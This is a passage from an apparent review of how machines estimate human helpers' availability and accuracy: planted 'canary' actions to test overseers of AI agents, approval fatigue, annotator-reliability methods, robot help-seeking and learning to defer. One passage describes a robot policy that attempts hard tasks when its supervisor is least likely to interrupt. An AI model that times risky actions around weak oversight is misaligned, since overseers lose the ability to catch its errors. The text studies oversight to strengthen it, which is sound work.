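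Canaries would be harder to run in live work than in an experiment. The system has to stop a planted command from executing if the overseer approves it, without making the command look different from real ones. It also has to keep the overseer's trust. If one action in 1,000 is truly dangerous and one in 50 is a planted danger, about 20 of every 21 dangerous actions the overseer sees are tests. An overseer who realises this may refuse a real attack but not bother to report it. The overseer may also think the agent makes far more mistakes than it does.

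Buser and colleagues warn that if airport screeners encounter threats only as images planted by software, a screener who suspects a threat and learns that the software did not plant it may assume the bag is safe. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

### When nobody knows the right answers

If several people judge the same cases, a machine can estimate their reliability without knowing the correct answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

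The method alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates of everyone's error rates to work out the probable truth in each case. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that the truth is k is proportional to

(share of cases of type k) × (product over all people of the chance that each would give the answer they gave if the truth were k)

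The second step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. To estimate how often a person answers j when the truth is k, it adds up the probabilities of k over the cases where the person answered j, then divides by the sum of the probabilities of k over all the cases the person judged. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora each judge the same 100 actions, half of them dangerous. For simplicity, assume each person is equally accurate on dangerous and safe actions. All three agree on 44 actions. Ada disagrees with the other two on 12, Ben on 14, and Cora on 30.

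A majority vote gives a starting guess at the truth. Ada agrees with the majority on 88 actions, Ben on 86 and Cora on 70, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70.

On the 12 actions where Ada disagrees with both of the others, either she is right and they are both wrong, with a weight of 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037, or she is wrong and they are both right, with a weight of 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072. She therefore has a 34 percent chance of being right on each of these actions. Repeating this for the other actions and averaging each person's chances of being right gives new accuracies of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

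| Who disagrees with the other two | Actions | Chance that this person is right, first round | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 12 | 34% | 60% |
| Ben | 14 | 26% | 23% |
| Cora | 30 | 5% | 4% |

By the end, Ada is more likely to be right than Ben and Cora together, so the method overturns the majority vote on those 12 actions. The counts in this example are exactly the averages for people with these accuracies, so a real set of 100 actions would give rougher estimates.

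The method works because agreement contains information about accuracy. If two people with accuracies a and b make their mistakes independently, then

2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Ada and Ben agree on 74 actions, Ada and Cora on 58, and Ben and Cora on 56. These counts give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. One solution is 0.90 for Ada, 0.80 for Ben and 0.60 for Cora. Another is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, which would mean that everyone is usually wrong. The version of the method in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts each person's estimated accuracy at a random value between 50 and 100 percent to avoid solutions of the second kind.

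With only two people, agreement gives one equation for two unknown reliabilities, so it can't show on its own which person is more reliable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, using 400 answers from people to set the starting values.

### Shared mistakes

The equations hold only if people's mistakes are independent given the correct answer. Suppose Ben and Cora stop studying the actions and rely on the agent's own summary, which is right 60 percent of the time. They then agree with each other on every action, and each agrees with Ada on 58 percent. The equations give Ben and Cora an accuracy of 100 percent and Ada one of 58 percent. Ada is still right 90 percent of the time, but the method ranks her last because she doesn't share the others' mistakes.

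Approval fatigue could produce the same result. If two of three reviewers approve everything, the majority answer is always "safe", and each danger that the third reviewer catches counts as a false alarm. Adding reviewers with the same habit would only increase the method's confidence. Planting a few dangers would expose the problem, because the two who approve everything would miss them all.

### Following a person who changes

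Both the beta count and Dawid and Skene's method assume that a person's error rates stay constant. Suppose an overseer has caught 80 percent of planted items over a long period, giving Beta(88, 22), and then suddenly starts catching only 40 percent. After ten more planted items and four catches, the estimate has fallen only from 0.80 to 92/120, or about 0.77.

One remedy is to discount old answers. If the machine multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, its estimate rests on the equivalent of about ten results. After the same ten results, the estimate would be about 0.54. But relying on so few results makes the estimate less stable. For someone who steadily catches 80 percent, chance alone would typically move it by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Discounting also doesn't provide evidence any faster. With one planted item in every 50 requests, those ten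 results still take 500 requests.

A hidden-state model can do better between tests because it includes an assumption about how people change. In the earlier example, each request had a 2 percent chance of tiring an alert person, so the chance that they were still alert after fifty requests was 36 percent. If an alert overseer catches 90 percent of dangers and a tired one 60 percent, the model's estimate of the overseer's catch rate falls from 90 to 71 percent over those fifty requests, even without a new test. If the overseer then catches a planted item, the chance that they are alert rises to 46 percent, and if they miss it, the chance falls to 13 percent.

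The machine can use the same rule to add other evidence, such as very short reviews. It can also account for the chance that a person recovers after a break, which plain discounting can't represent. Recurrent neural networks, which carry forward a summary of a person's earlier answers, can learn such patterns without a designer defining the states. A robot can estimate availability with the same kind of counting if it records whether each request got an answer.

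The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed rate of tiring, and planted items are better suited to estimating that rate for a group than for one person. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Each saw only about five planted images per session, far too few to detect a decline in one screener's performance that day. But over four months the group saw more than 6,000, enough to show that hit rates fell during a session only when bags were arriving quickly.

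In that study, lasting differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 percent of the variation in hits and misses, while differences between sessions by the same screener accounted for 3.4 percent. The study may understate the effect of fatigue because screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and they worked for 35 minutes on average.

### Hard cases and selected cases

A person's reliability also depends on the case. Dawid and Skene's method ignores this, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A later model called GLAD adds it. In GLAD, the chance that a person answers correctly is

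1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

where α is the person's ability and β is how easy the case is. Take a skilled reviewer with an ability of 2 and a weak one with 0.5. On an easy case, with β at 1.5, the skilled reviewer is right 95 percent of the time and the weak one 68 percent. On a hard case, with β at 0.2, the figures are 60 and 52 percent. If the skilled reviewer gets only hard cases and the weak one only easy cases, their records will show 60 and 68 percent, and the weak reviewer will look better.

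A machine can easily underestimate a skilled reviewer, because machines tend to ask people about the cases they can't settle themselves. Suppose a tenth of all cases are hard, and the reviewer is right on 60 percent of those and about 92 percent of an ordinary mix. If the machine asks only about hard cases, its records will show 60 percent accuracy. It might compare this with its own 80 percent accuracy on ordinary cases and stop asking, even if it would get only half of the hard ones right. It would then collect no more answers from the reviewer and could not discover its mistake.

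The fairest way to compare helpers is to give them all the same cases. Where that is impractical, the machine can send each person a random sample of ordinary cases, or record how hard each case was and adjust for it. Airports choose planted threats and their positions at random, so differences in difficulty even out only over many images. This is one reason screeners need to see a hundred or more planted images before their scores are informative.

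A machine can also observe only some of an overseer's mistakes. If the overseer approves a harmful command, the damage may reveal the mistake, but if they refuse a harmless one, nothing happens and the mistake stays hidden. A record built from outcomes alone would therefore contain the overseer's misses and almost none of their false alarms, so a very cautious overseer would look nearly perfect.

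### When people disagree about what is risky

These methods all assume that each case has a right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) questions this assumption for the approval of agents' actions. The study used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard, including disguised attacks, harmless commands that look alarming, and ambiguous steps such as installing a software package. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly rule-following, and in each role labelled every action as safe, needing approval or blocked.

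Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends a similar measure for two people, Cohen's kappa, to larger groups. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If two reviewers each labeled actions at random, calling 90 percent of them safe, they would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agreed 91 percent of the time, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

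The three simulated reviewers had an overall kappa of 0.52. The cautious and rule-following reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with the cautious one (0.42) and the rule-following one (0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how readily each reviewer calls an action safe (criterion) rather than how well each can tell safe actions from unsafe ones (sensitivity).

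Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for how risky an action is. The result is weak evidence about people, because some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk. Real overseers at one company might agree more, because they share the same rules and know the project, or less, because people differ in ways that three short descriptions don't capture. Agreement would probably also be higher on more ordinary actions.

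A machine still faces this problem even if the figure is uncertain. Given these labels, Dawid and Skene's method would probably rate the pragmatic reviewer as the least reliable, because the other two agree more with each other. Checking against a reference set does not avoid this, because the result depends on who wrote the set. Turan marked 42 actions as safe, close to the cautious reviewer's 45, but someone more relaxed could have written a set that favoured the pragmatic reviewer. Dawid and Skene's method also produces a "true" answer to questions that may not have one. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to combine several observers' opinions of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people in short video clips were. If the observers share a mistaken idea of what boredom looks like, the method's answer will repeat their mistake.

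Turan recommends measuring both the person and the machine against the true outcome when it eventually becomes known, as it often does with bank fraud. For other decisions, a machine can limit its estimate of reliability to planted actions that nearly everyone would call dangerous or safe. It can also show a reviewer two similar actions, hours apart. If the reviewer refuses the first and approves the second, the machine would still need more cases to tell whether the difference came from the reviewer's attention, their criterion or luck.

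## Planning whom to ask, and when

After a machine has estimated how often its helpers answer and how often they are right, it still has to decide whether to ask, whom to ask and where to find that person. Most planning methods first compare what the machine can expect to achieve with and without an answer.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is the amount by which an answer improves the expected result of a decision:

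value = (expected result of deciding after the answer) − (expected result of deciding now)

A machine should ask when this value outweighs the burden of asking. In the earlier example, a robot was 75 percent sure which of two turns was correct and stood to gain or lose 10 points, so it could expect 5 points without asking. A helper who is always right would raise that to 10, so the answer is worth 5 points. If the helper is right only 70 percent of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the robot should keep its own choice whatever the helper says.

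The decision to ask should depend on the stakes as much as on the robot's confidence. A perfect answer would be worth 2.75 points if the penalty for the wrong turn were 1 point, and 27.5 points if it were 100. A robot that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level ignores this difference. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but unacceptable if it can't.

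A robot can also check for itself, for example by driving closer to a door to read its number. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied how to choose among observations that each use up limited resources, as a doctor does when deciding which tests to run before treatment. Asking a person is another such observation, which takes that person's time and has its own error rate.

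### From an oracle to office workers

In the oracular POMDP of Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, the oracle is the robot's only source of observations, so uncertainty builds up between consultations. If each move has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that ten moves have all worked is 35 percent, so consulting the oracle is worth more after ten moves than at the start.

This arrangement separates gathering information from acting, which makes planning easier. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2008) presents a method that first solves the simpler problem in which the robot always knows its state, then uses that solution to estimate the value of consulting the oracle. Researchers still work on closely related problems. In *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (Kapoor and Nair, 2025), for example, an agent incurs a penalty each time it checks its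 state and must decide when to check.

Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the oracle with ordinary people in known places. They called their model a HOP-POMDP, for "human observation provider". The person at location s has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of asking λ:

α = the sum of P(o | s, ask) over every possible answer o

P(no answer | s, ask) = 1 − α

η = P(correct answer | s, ask) / α

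The robot loses λ points only if the person answers. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this lets the robot take more risks, because it loses fewer points on average by trying someone who is often out than by asking someone who is always in. The penalty can differ between people, but the robot needs all the penalty values before it plans.

If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action other than asking again. It finds this action with an approximation called QMDP, which scores each action as if the robot would learn its true state one step later.

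### Two rooms

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their model on a small problem in which a robot chooses action B or C and ends up in one of two rooms, without knowing which. B leads to the left-hand room 75 percent of the time and to the right-hand room otherwise. C does the reverse. In each room, one exit earns 10 points and the other loses 10, and which exit is correct depends on the room. The person in the left-hand room answers 70 percent of the time and the person in the right-hand room 40 percent, so silence makes it more likely that the robot is in the right-hand room. The robot loses 1 point for each answered question.

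The following values are a calculation from these numbers, assuming that anyone who answers is right.

| Plan | Chance of an answer | Confidence in the likelier room after silence | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | – | – | 5.0 |
| Action B, then ask | 62.5% | 60% | 6.4 |
| Action C, then ask | 47.5% | 86% | 8.0 |

The best plan is the one that gets fewer answers. After C, the robot is probably in the right room, where people seldom answer, so silence raises its confidence that it is there from 75 to 86 percent. After B, the robot is probably in the left room, where people usually answer, so silence lowers its confidence that it is there to 60 percent.

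A robot that treated silence as uninformative would rank the plans wrongly. It would assume that its confidence stayed at 75 percent after an unanswered question, so it would value B at 7.5 points and C at 6.9. It would choose B and earn 6.4 points on average, when it could have earned 8.0.

The plans also depend on how accurate the helpers are. If both helpers are right only half the time, and name the other room when they are wrong, their answers give no information about where the robot is. Asking is then worth 4.4 points after B and 4.5 after C, both less than the 5 points for not asking. Asking after C is better than not asking only if the helpers are right more than about 68 percent of the time, and asking after B only if they are right more than about 89 percent of the time.

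Rosenthal and colleagues used the same method to plan the longer route past occupied offices in their own building. Their model had 60 locations, 37 of them offices, and the robot earned 100 points for reaching a laboratory. They do not report sending a robot along the route.

### Learning who answers

A robot seldom knows how available and accurate its helpers are before it starts work. Rosenthal and colleagues developed an algorithm, LM-HOP, that estimates both while the robot works. At each step, the robot either follows its current plan or takes a random action to learn more. When someone answers a question, the robot raises its estimate of availability at each place it might be, in proportion to the probability that it is there. When nobody answers, it lowers those estimates, weighted the same way. An answer also raises the estimated accuracy of the person at the location named in the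 answer, but only to the extent that the robot already believed it was there.

Computing a new plan is slow, so the robot does it only when its records differ significantly from what the current plan assumes. For example, if the plan assumes an availability of 70 percent, 50 questions should get 35 answers. The robot would keep the plan if it got 29 answers but compute a new one if it got 28.

In simulation, the robot estimated availabilities of 67 and 41 percent when the true figures were 70 and 40. It needed 20 to 30 new plans to learn availability alone, and 30 to 40 to learn accuracy as well. Earlier methods needed between 1,000 and 1 million new plans on problems of similar size. The estimates settled within 1,000 to 2,000 runs. At ten trips a day, even 1,000 runs would take more than three months, and the people in the offices might have changed their habits by then.

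Learning also lowered the robot's score. It averaged 3.0 points while using LM-HOP, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start. A robot that never explored averaged 4.7, although it scored very little when it first chose the path with the less available helper. The researchers varied the helpers' availability and accuracy but do not say which settings these averages cover, so the averages can't be compared directly with the 8.0 above.

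LM-HOP can attribute silence to the wrong person. Suppose a robot is in the right room, which is empty, but assigns a 75 percent probability to being in the left room, where the person always answers. When nobody answers, it counts the silence three times as heavily against that person as against the empty room. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may therefore never reach the true values. The robot could reduce this problem by recording the silence only after it had passed a landmark and worked out where it had been.

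### Going to find someone

Some help is useful only in a particular place. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon have no arms, so somebody has to press the lift buttons for them. In Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, the robot first waits at the lift for someone who is using it anyway. If nobody comes, it chooses an office to visit. Leaving out the smaller terms for a helper who turns out to be unnecessary or doesn't know what to do, the expected cost of visiting an office is

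travel + α × (interruption + w × walk back) + (1 − α × w) × cost of trying elsewhere

where w is the probability that a person who is in agrees to help. Suppose an interruption costs 2 points, trying elsewhere costs 10, and 80 percent of people agree. An office one minute away whose occupant is in 30 percent of the time costs about 9.4 points, counting each minute of travel as a point. An office two minutes away whose occupant is in 90 percent of the time costs about 8.0, so the robot should go to the further one.

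Rosenthal and Veloso based the costs on a survey of 50 people. How busy people were, how recently the robot had asked them and how often it asked each week all affected whether they expected to help. Wasted trips also made them less willing to help again. After helping at an empty lift, 69 percent said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47 percent said so if they had walked there and found someone else who could have helped. These are predictions, and most respondents had presumably never encountered the robot.

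### Helpful people and busy people

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, measured how people responded when a robot asked for help. They recruited 140 people online to play an office computer technician who walked between rooms and fixed machines, often against a time limit. A mail robot sometimes stopped them and asked them to lead it to a room. Across 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the right room 29.3 percent of the time, clicked "Can't help" 21.3 percent, and ignored the robot 45.3 percent. In most of the remaining cases, they agreed to help but didn't follow through.

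The researchers fitted this model:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 × b − 8.60 × b × ρ

Here h is the person's latent helpfulness, a lasting trait that the robot can't observe directly. Its mean across people is 0 and its variance is 5.89. Busyness, b, is the minimum time the person needs for their own task divided by the time they have for it, so it is 0 when they have no deadline. Frequency, ρ, is the share of the last five meetings in which the robot asked for help.

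The table shows the fitted model applied to people of average helpfulness and to people one standard deviation below and above average. "Busy" means a b of one-third, which left barely enough time for the person's own task. "Fairly busy" means a b of one-seventh, which left barely enough time to do that task and help.

| Situation | Less helpful | Average | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time, any frequency | 8% | 49% | 92% |
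| Fairly busy, robot asks one time in five | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Fairly busy, robot asks every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| Busy, robot asks one time in five | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| Busy, robot asks every time | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

Frequent requests made people less likely to help when they were busy, but had no significant effect during their free time. Fong's volunteers similarly grew tired of questions while they were trying to drive. The effect is narrower than the general dislike of frequent requests that people expressed in Rosenthal and Veloso's survey. The sessions lasted about 35 minutes, too short to test whether weeks of requests would wear people down even in their free time.

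Differences between people mattered about as much as the situation. For people outside its training data, the full model predicted 78 percent of responses correctly. Accuracy fell to 70 percent without the personal trait and to 71 percent without busyness and frequency. Always predicting that nobody would help was correct 69 percent of the time.

Nanavati and colleagues then put the model into a planner. The robot earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 for each request. Without help, it guessed among 31 rooms. With this scoring, a single request is worthwhile when the chance of help is above about 21 percent. The robot should therefore ask an average person who is fairly busy, unless it has been asking a lot, but not one who is busy. It may also ask a stranger with a lower chance of helping, because it can use what it learns when they meet again.

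The robot updates its estimate of a person's helpfulness after each request, but more slowly than it would under Bayes' rule alone. The model mispredicts 22 percent of responses, and people gave reasons for refusing that the model doesn't include, such as being asked to go in the wrong direction. The slower update keeps the robot from concluding that someone is unhelpful after one refusal.

In a second study with 100 people, the researchers compared this planner with two simpler ones. Each person met two robots 20 times each, one using the full planner and the other using one of the simpler ones.

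| What the planner modelled | Points | Right rooms | Requests | Requests without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and situation | 2.74 | 4.29 | 7.76 | 3.93 |
| Situation only | 1.87 | 3.80 | 9.64 | 6.38 |
| Person only | 1.80 | 3.88 | 10.40 | 6.92 |

The full planner scored about 1.5 times as many points with at least 1.2 times fewer requests. However, the robot reached at most about an eighth more rooms, and roughly half of the gain in points came from lower penalties for asking questions. The advantage would shrink if the penalty per question were smaller. Participants noticed the difference, and one wrote that the robot had stopped them at more appropriate times, such as during a break.

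A robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to those people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could put an unfair burden on women, whom others often expect to be more obliging, and suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. The model also treats helpfulness as fixed. The researchers expect it to follow gradual changes but did not test this. At first, the model would not distinguish someone who becomes less willing over a long shift from someone who had just said no a few times.

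### Counting the chance of a refusal

MICoBot, the robot that negotiates over household tasks, handles unwillingness with a simpler calculation. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* describes how it compares the time that the robot and the person would each need for a step. It multiplies the person's time by a factor for the higher value of human effort, then divides by the estimated probability that the person will agree. If a step takes a person 20 seconds and human effort counts double, the adjusted time is 50 seconds for someone who agrees 80 percent of the time and 800 seconds for someone who agrees 5 percent of the time. If the robot would need 200 seconds, allowing for its failures, it should ask the first person for help but try the step itself with the second.

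Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot that a language model controlled directly. MICoBot completed 78 percent of its tasks and the other robot 28 percent. Most of that gap probably doesn't come from estimating willingness, because the language model often gave the robot steps it physically couldn't do. People also did more of the work with MICoBot, completing 40 percent of the steps, compared with 18 percent with the other robot.

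### When the supervisor may step in

A supervisor can stop a robot as well as answer or decline its requests, so a robot that plans its requests has to predict interruptions too. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this with a simulated robot that took items from grocery shelves. In each trial, the robot either tried to take the item by itself or asked the supervisor to steer its arm. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failed one lost 4, and an interrupted one earned nothing. Asking earned 1 point.

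When an obstacle was in the way, the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth an average of 1.25 points, slightly more than asking. The researchers estimated from 33 students' behaviour that supervisors with high trust allowed 94 percent of these hard attempts and those with low trust allowed 43 percent. After accounting for interruptions, an attempt was worth about 1.18 points under high trust and 0.54 under low trust.

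The robot can't observe trust, so the researchers modeled it as a hidden state in a POMDP. The robot updates its estimate of trust after each success, failure or interruption. Under the resulting policy, it never asks for help with easy items, and it asks for help with hard ones when the estimated probability of high trust is about 0.73 or lower. Comparing the immediate payoffs alone gives almost the same threshold, so any later benefit from building trust seems to have had little influence.

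In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with one that ignored trust. The second policy never asked for help, because attempting a hard item was worth 1.02 points on average and asking for help was worth 1. Because these values are so close, asking for help with every hard item would have looked nearly as good. Mangalindan and colleagues did not test that rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tracking trust and how much from asking for help at all.

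They also suggest that asking can repair trust. In their model, a request about a hard item turns low trust into high trust 13 percent of the time, but the uncertainty in that estimate is 17 percentage points. A second experiment, by Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gives a more detailed picture, though from only 11 people. They supervised the robot while using a mouse to follow a moving ball, and rated their trust after every trial. The fitted model keeps 92 percent of the previous trust and adds an amount that depends on what happened:

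next trust = 0.92 × current trust + effect of the trial

The effect on trust is 0.52 after a request about a hard item and 0.26 after a request about an easy one. A supervisor whose trust is 5 on the scale of 0 to 10 would rise to about 5.1 after a request about a hard item and fall to about 4.9 after one about an easy item. A supervisor already at 7 would barely change after a request about a hard item. Asking seems to raise trust when the supervisor can see why the robot needs help and doesn't yet trust it much.

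Requests also let people concentrate on the ball, because the robot stood still until they took control. When the robot worked alone, they had to keep checking whether to stop it.

Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of the 39 people in their first experiment, partly for inattention, such as constantly checking a phone. A working robot would need to model such people. The policy is also awkward when the supervisor's job is to prevent accidents, because it attempts hard items when the supervisor is least likely to interrupt, and a quarter of those attempts fail.

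### When requests reduce the workload

The models above treat each request as a burden on the person, but a person who gets no requests may have to watch the robot all the time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* tested this with 20 people who supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked its photographs of objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule, asking when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, it used a policy trained on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help.

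| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked. Participants said that requests freed them from constant monitoring, especially when they were busy with the photographs. A planner that penalizes every request should therefore also account for the monitoring that requests make unnecessary.

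The training data leave out most of what such a robot would need to know about a distracted person. The simulated supervisors always responded at once. The robot also earned a point for an unanswered request if it stayed stuck, on the grounds that the request was justified. A stuck robot therefore had no incentive to learn that a particular person rarely responds.

### Several helpers, or several machines

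A robot with a choice of helpers has to balance skill against workload. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents a system for a nursing robot with one helper in the room and another at a remote screen. The system rates each problem from 0 to 1 on the physical ability, thought and speed it requires. It also keeps a lower and an upper bound on each person's abilities, and narrows them based on which problems that person solves in time. Someone with bounds of 0.4 and 0.8 scores 1 on any requirement up to 0.4, 0.75 on a requirement of 0.5, and 0 on any requirement above 0.8. The system combines these scores with the problem's urgency and the person's past speed, subtracts a penalty for their share of the work so far, and picks the person with the highest total.

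In simulation, the two helpers solved 95 percent of problems in time with this system and 78 percent with random assignment. Random assignment is a weak comparison. The local helper took at most 50 seconds and the time limit was never shorter than that, so sending every problem to the local helper would have solved them all in time. Spreading the work lowered the system's success rate, but it makes sense if the local helper has patients to look after.

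The reverse problem arises when several AI agents depend on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, and it can send the manager a question at any point. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The model assigns separate penalties to sending a question and answering it, so an agent that finds the information in time can withdraw its question and avoid the second penalty.

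Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the chance that the records contain the information and a is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

With p at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the chance is 30 percent for the first search, 21 percent for the second and 14 percent for the third. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

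An agent with other work to do can finish sooner if it asks for help before starting that work. Suppose the person has a one-in-four chance of being available in each period, and the agent has four periods of other work. If the agent asks at the start and works while it waits, it finishes after 5.3 periods on average, compared with 8 if it does the work first and then asks. Waiting for the person, unlike searching the records, takes no time away from the other work.

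Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that scores each agent separately can always choose the best question for the person to answer next, because the right choice depends on everything else in the queue. Their method calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the person is equally likely to be available in every period, however many questions they have already answered.

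## Learning to defer to experts who tire

The planners above need an estimate of how often each helper is right. Learning to defer makes this estimate from data, separately for each case. A system trains on past cases that include the correct answer and an expert's answer, and learns to choose between its own answer and the expert's. Most of this research concerns classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a fracture. Early methods assumed that an expert's accuracy never changes, but several papers from 2026 drop that assumption.

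### The basic rule

An older approach, rejection learning, hands a case to a person whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a set level, even if the person would do no better. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which also takes the person's errors into account.

The system has a classifier, which gives an answer h, and a rejector r, which is 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it keeps the case. If y is the correct answer and m is the expert's, training tries to minimise

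loss = average of (1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the share of cases that end with a wrong answer, whoever gave it. The rule that minimises it is to defer when

P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right on this case)

If the classifier is 70 percent sure that a scan is healthy, the system should defer to an expert who is right on 80 percent of such scans, but not to one who is right on 60 percent.

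Standard training methods improve a network through small adjustments, so they can't directly minimise this loss, which jumps between 0 and 1. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag solved this in 2020 by treating "defer" as an extra class. Training raises the score of the correct class and, if the expert was right, the score of "defer". With enough data, the scores become proportional to the probabilities in the rule. For the scan above and the better expert, "healthy" gets 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, "fracture" 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 and "defer" 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers.

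This rule selects one answer and discards the other, whereas the lost robot combined an occupant's answer with its own belief. The loss above also doesn't account for the expert's time, so the system would defer for even a tiny gain in accuracy. Many versions add a penalty for each referral.

### When the expert's accuracy changes

Mou and colleagues extend the rule by letting the expert's probability of being right depend on the time t:

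P(expert is right on this case at time t) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right on this case)

Only the left side changes, on the assumption that cases don't become harder or easier during the day. The system might therefore send a scan to a radiologist at nine in the morning but handle an identical one itself at five in the afternoon.

Tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier at some times and less accurate at others. Suppose the classifier is right 85 percent of the time all day, while the expert is right 95 percent of the time in the morning and 75 percent in the afternoon. Using either one all day gives 85 percent accuracy, but using the expert in the morning and the classifier in the afternoon gives 90 percent. If the expert's accuracy fell only to 88 percent, the system should defer to the expert all day, and tracking fatigue would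 not improve accuracy.

### FALCON and the fatigue curve

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, called FALCON, assumes that fatigue follows a curve with a particular shape. Accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases the expert has handled so far in the session. It starts at w₀ and rises to a peak as the expert warms up:

accuracy = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After ρ_peak cases, it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

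accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k × (ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here ρ_mid is the point where half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's examples, the expert starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 percent and has a floor of 70 percent. In a session of 200 cases, this expert would peak after 10 cases, then fall to 98 percent after 50, 85 percent after 75 and 72 percent after 100.

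The counter ρ goes up by one when the expert gets a case and stays the same when the classifier handles it. Each referral therefore affects how accurate the expert will be on later ones, so comparing the two probabilities case by case no longer gives the best result.

Suppose an expert is right 95 percent of the time for the first 50 referrals and 70 percent after that. The day begins with 50 easy cases, on which the classifier is right 94 percent of the time, and ends with 50 hard ones, on which it is right 65 percent of the time. The case-by-case rule sends every case to the expert, who is always slightly more accurate than the classifier, and the system gets 82.5 cases right on average. A system that planned ahead would leave the easy cases to the classifier, losing one percentage point of accuracy on them, so that the expert was fresh for the hard ones. It would get 94.5 right on average.

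FALCON learns such a plan through reinforcement learning. It trains on simulated sessions, receives a point for each correct final answer, and adjusts its policy to raise its score. The designer also sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases that go to the expert, such as 55 and 65 percent. If the policy refers too many cases during training, a penalty on referrals grows until it refers fewer. If it refers too few, a second penalty grows until it refers more. FALCON doesn't work out how much human review is worthwhile.

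Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets. They scored each method by roughly its average accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all human to all machine. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3.0 points, depending on the dataset. The researchers also tested three patterns of fatigue on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of 100 kinds of object.

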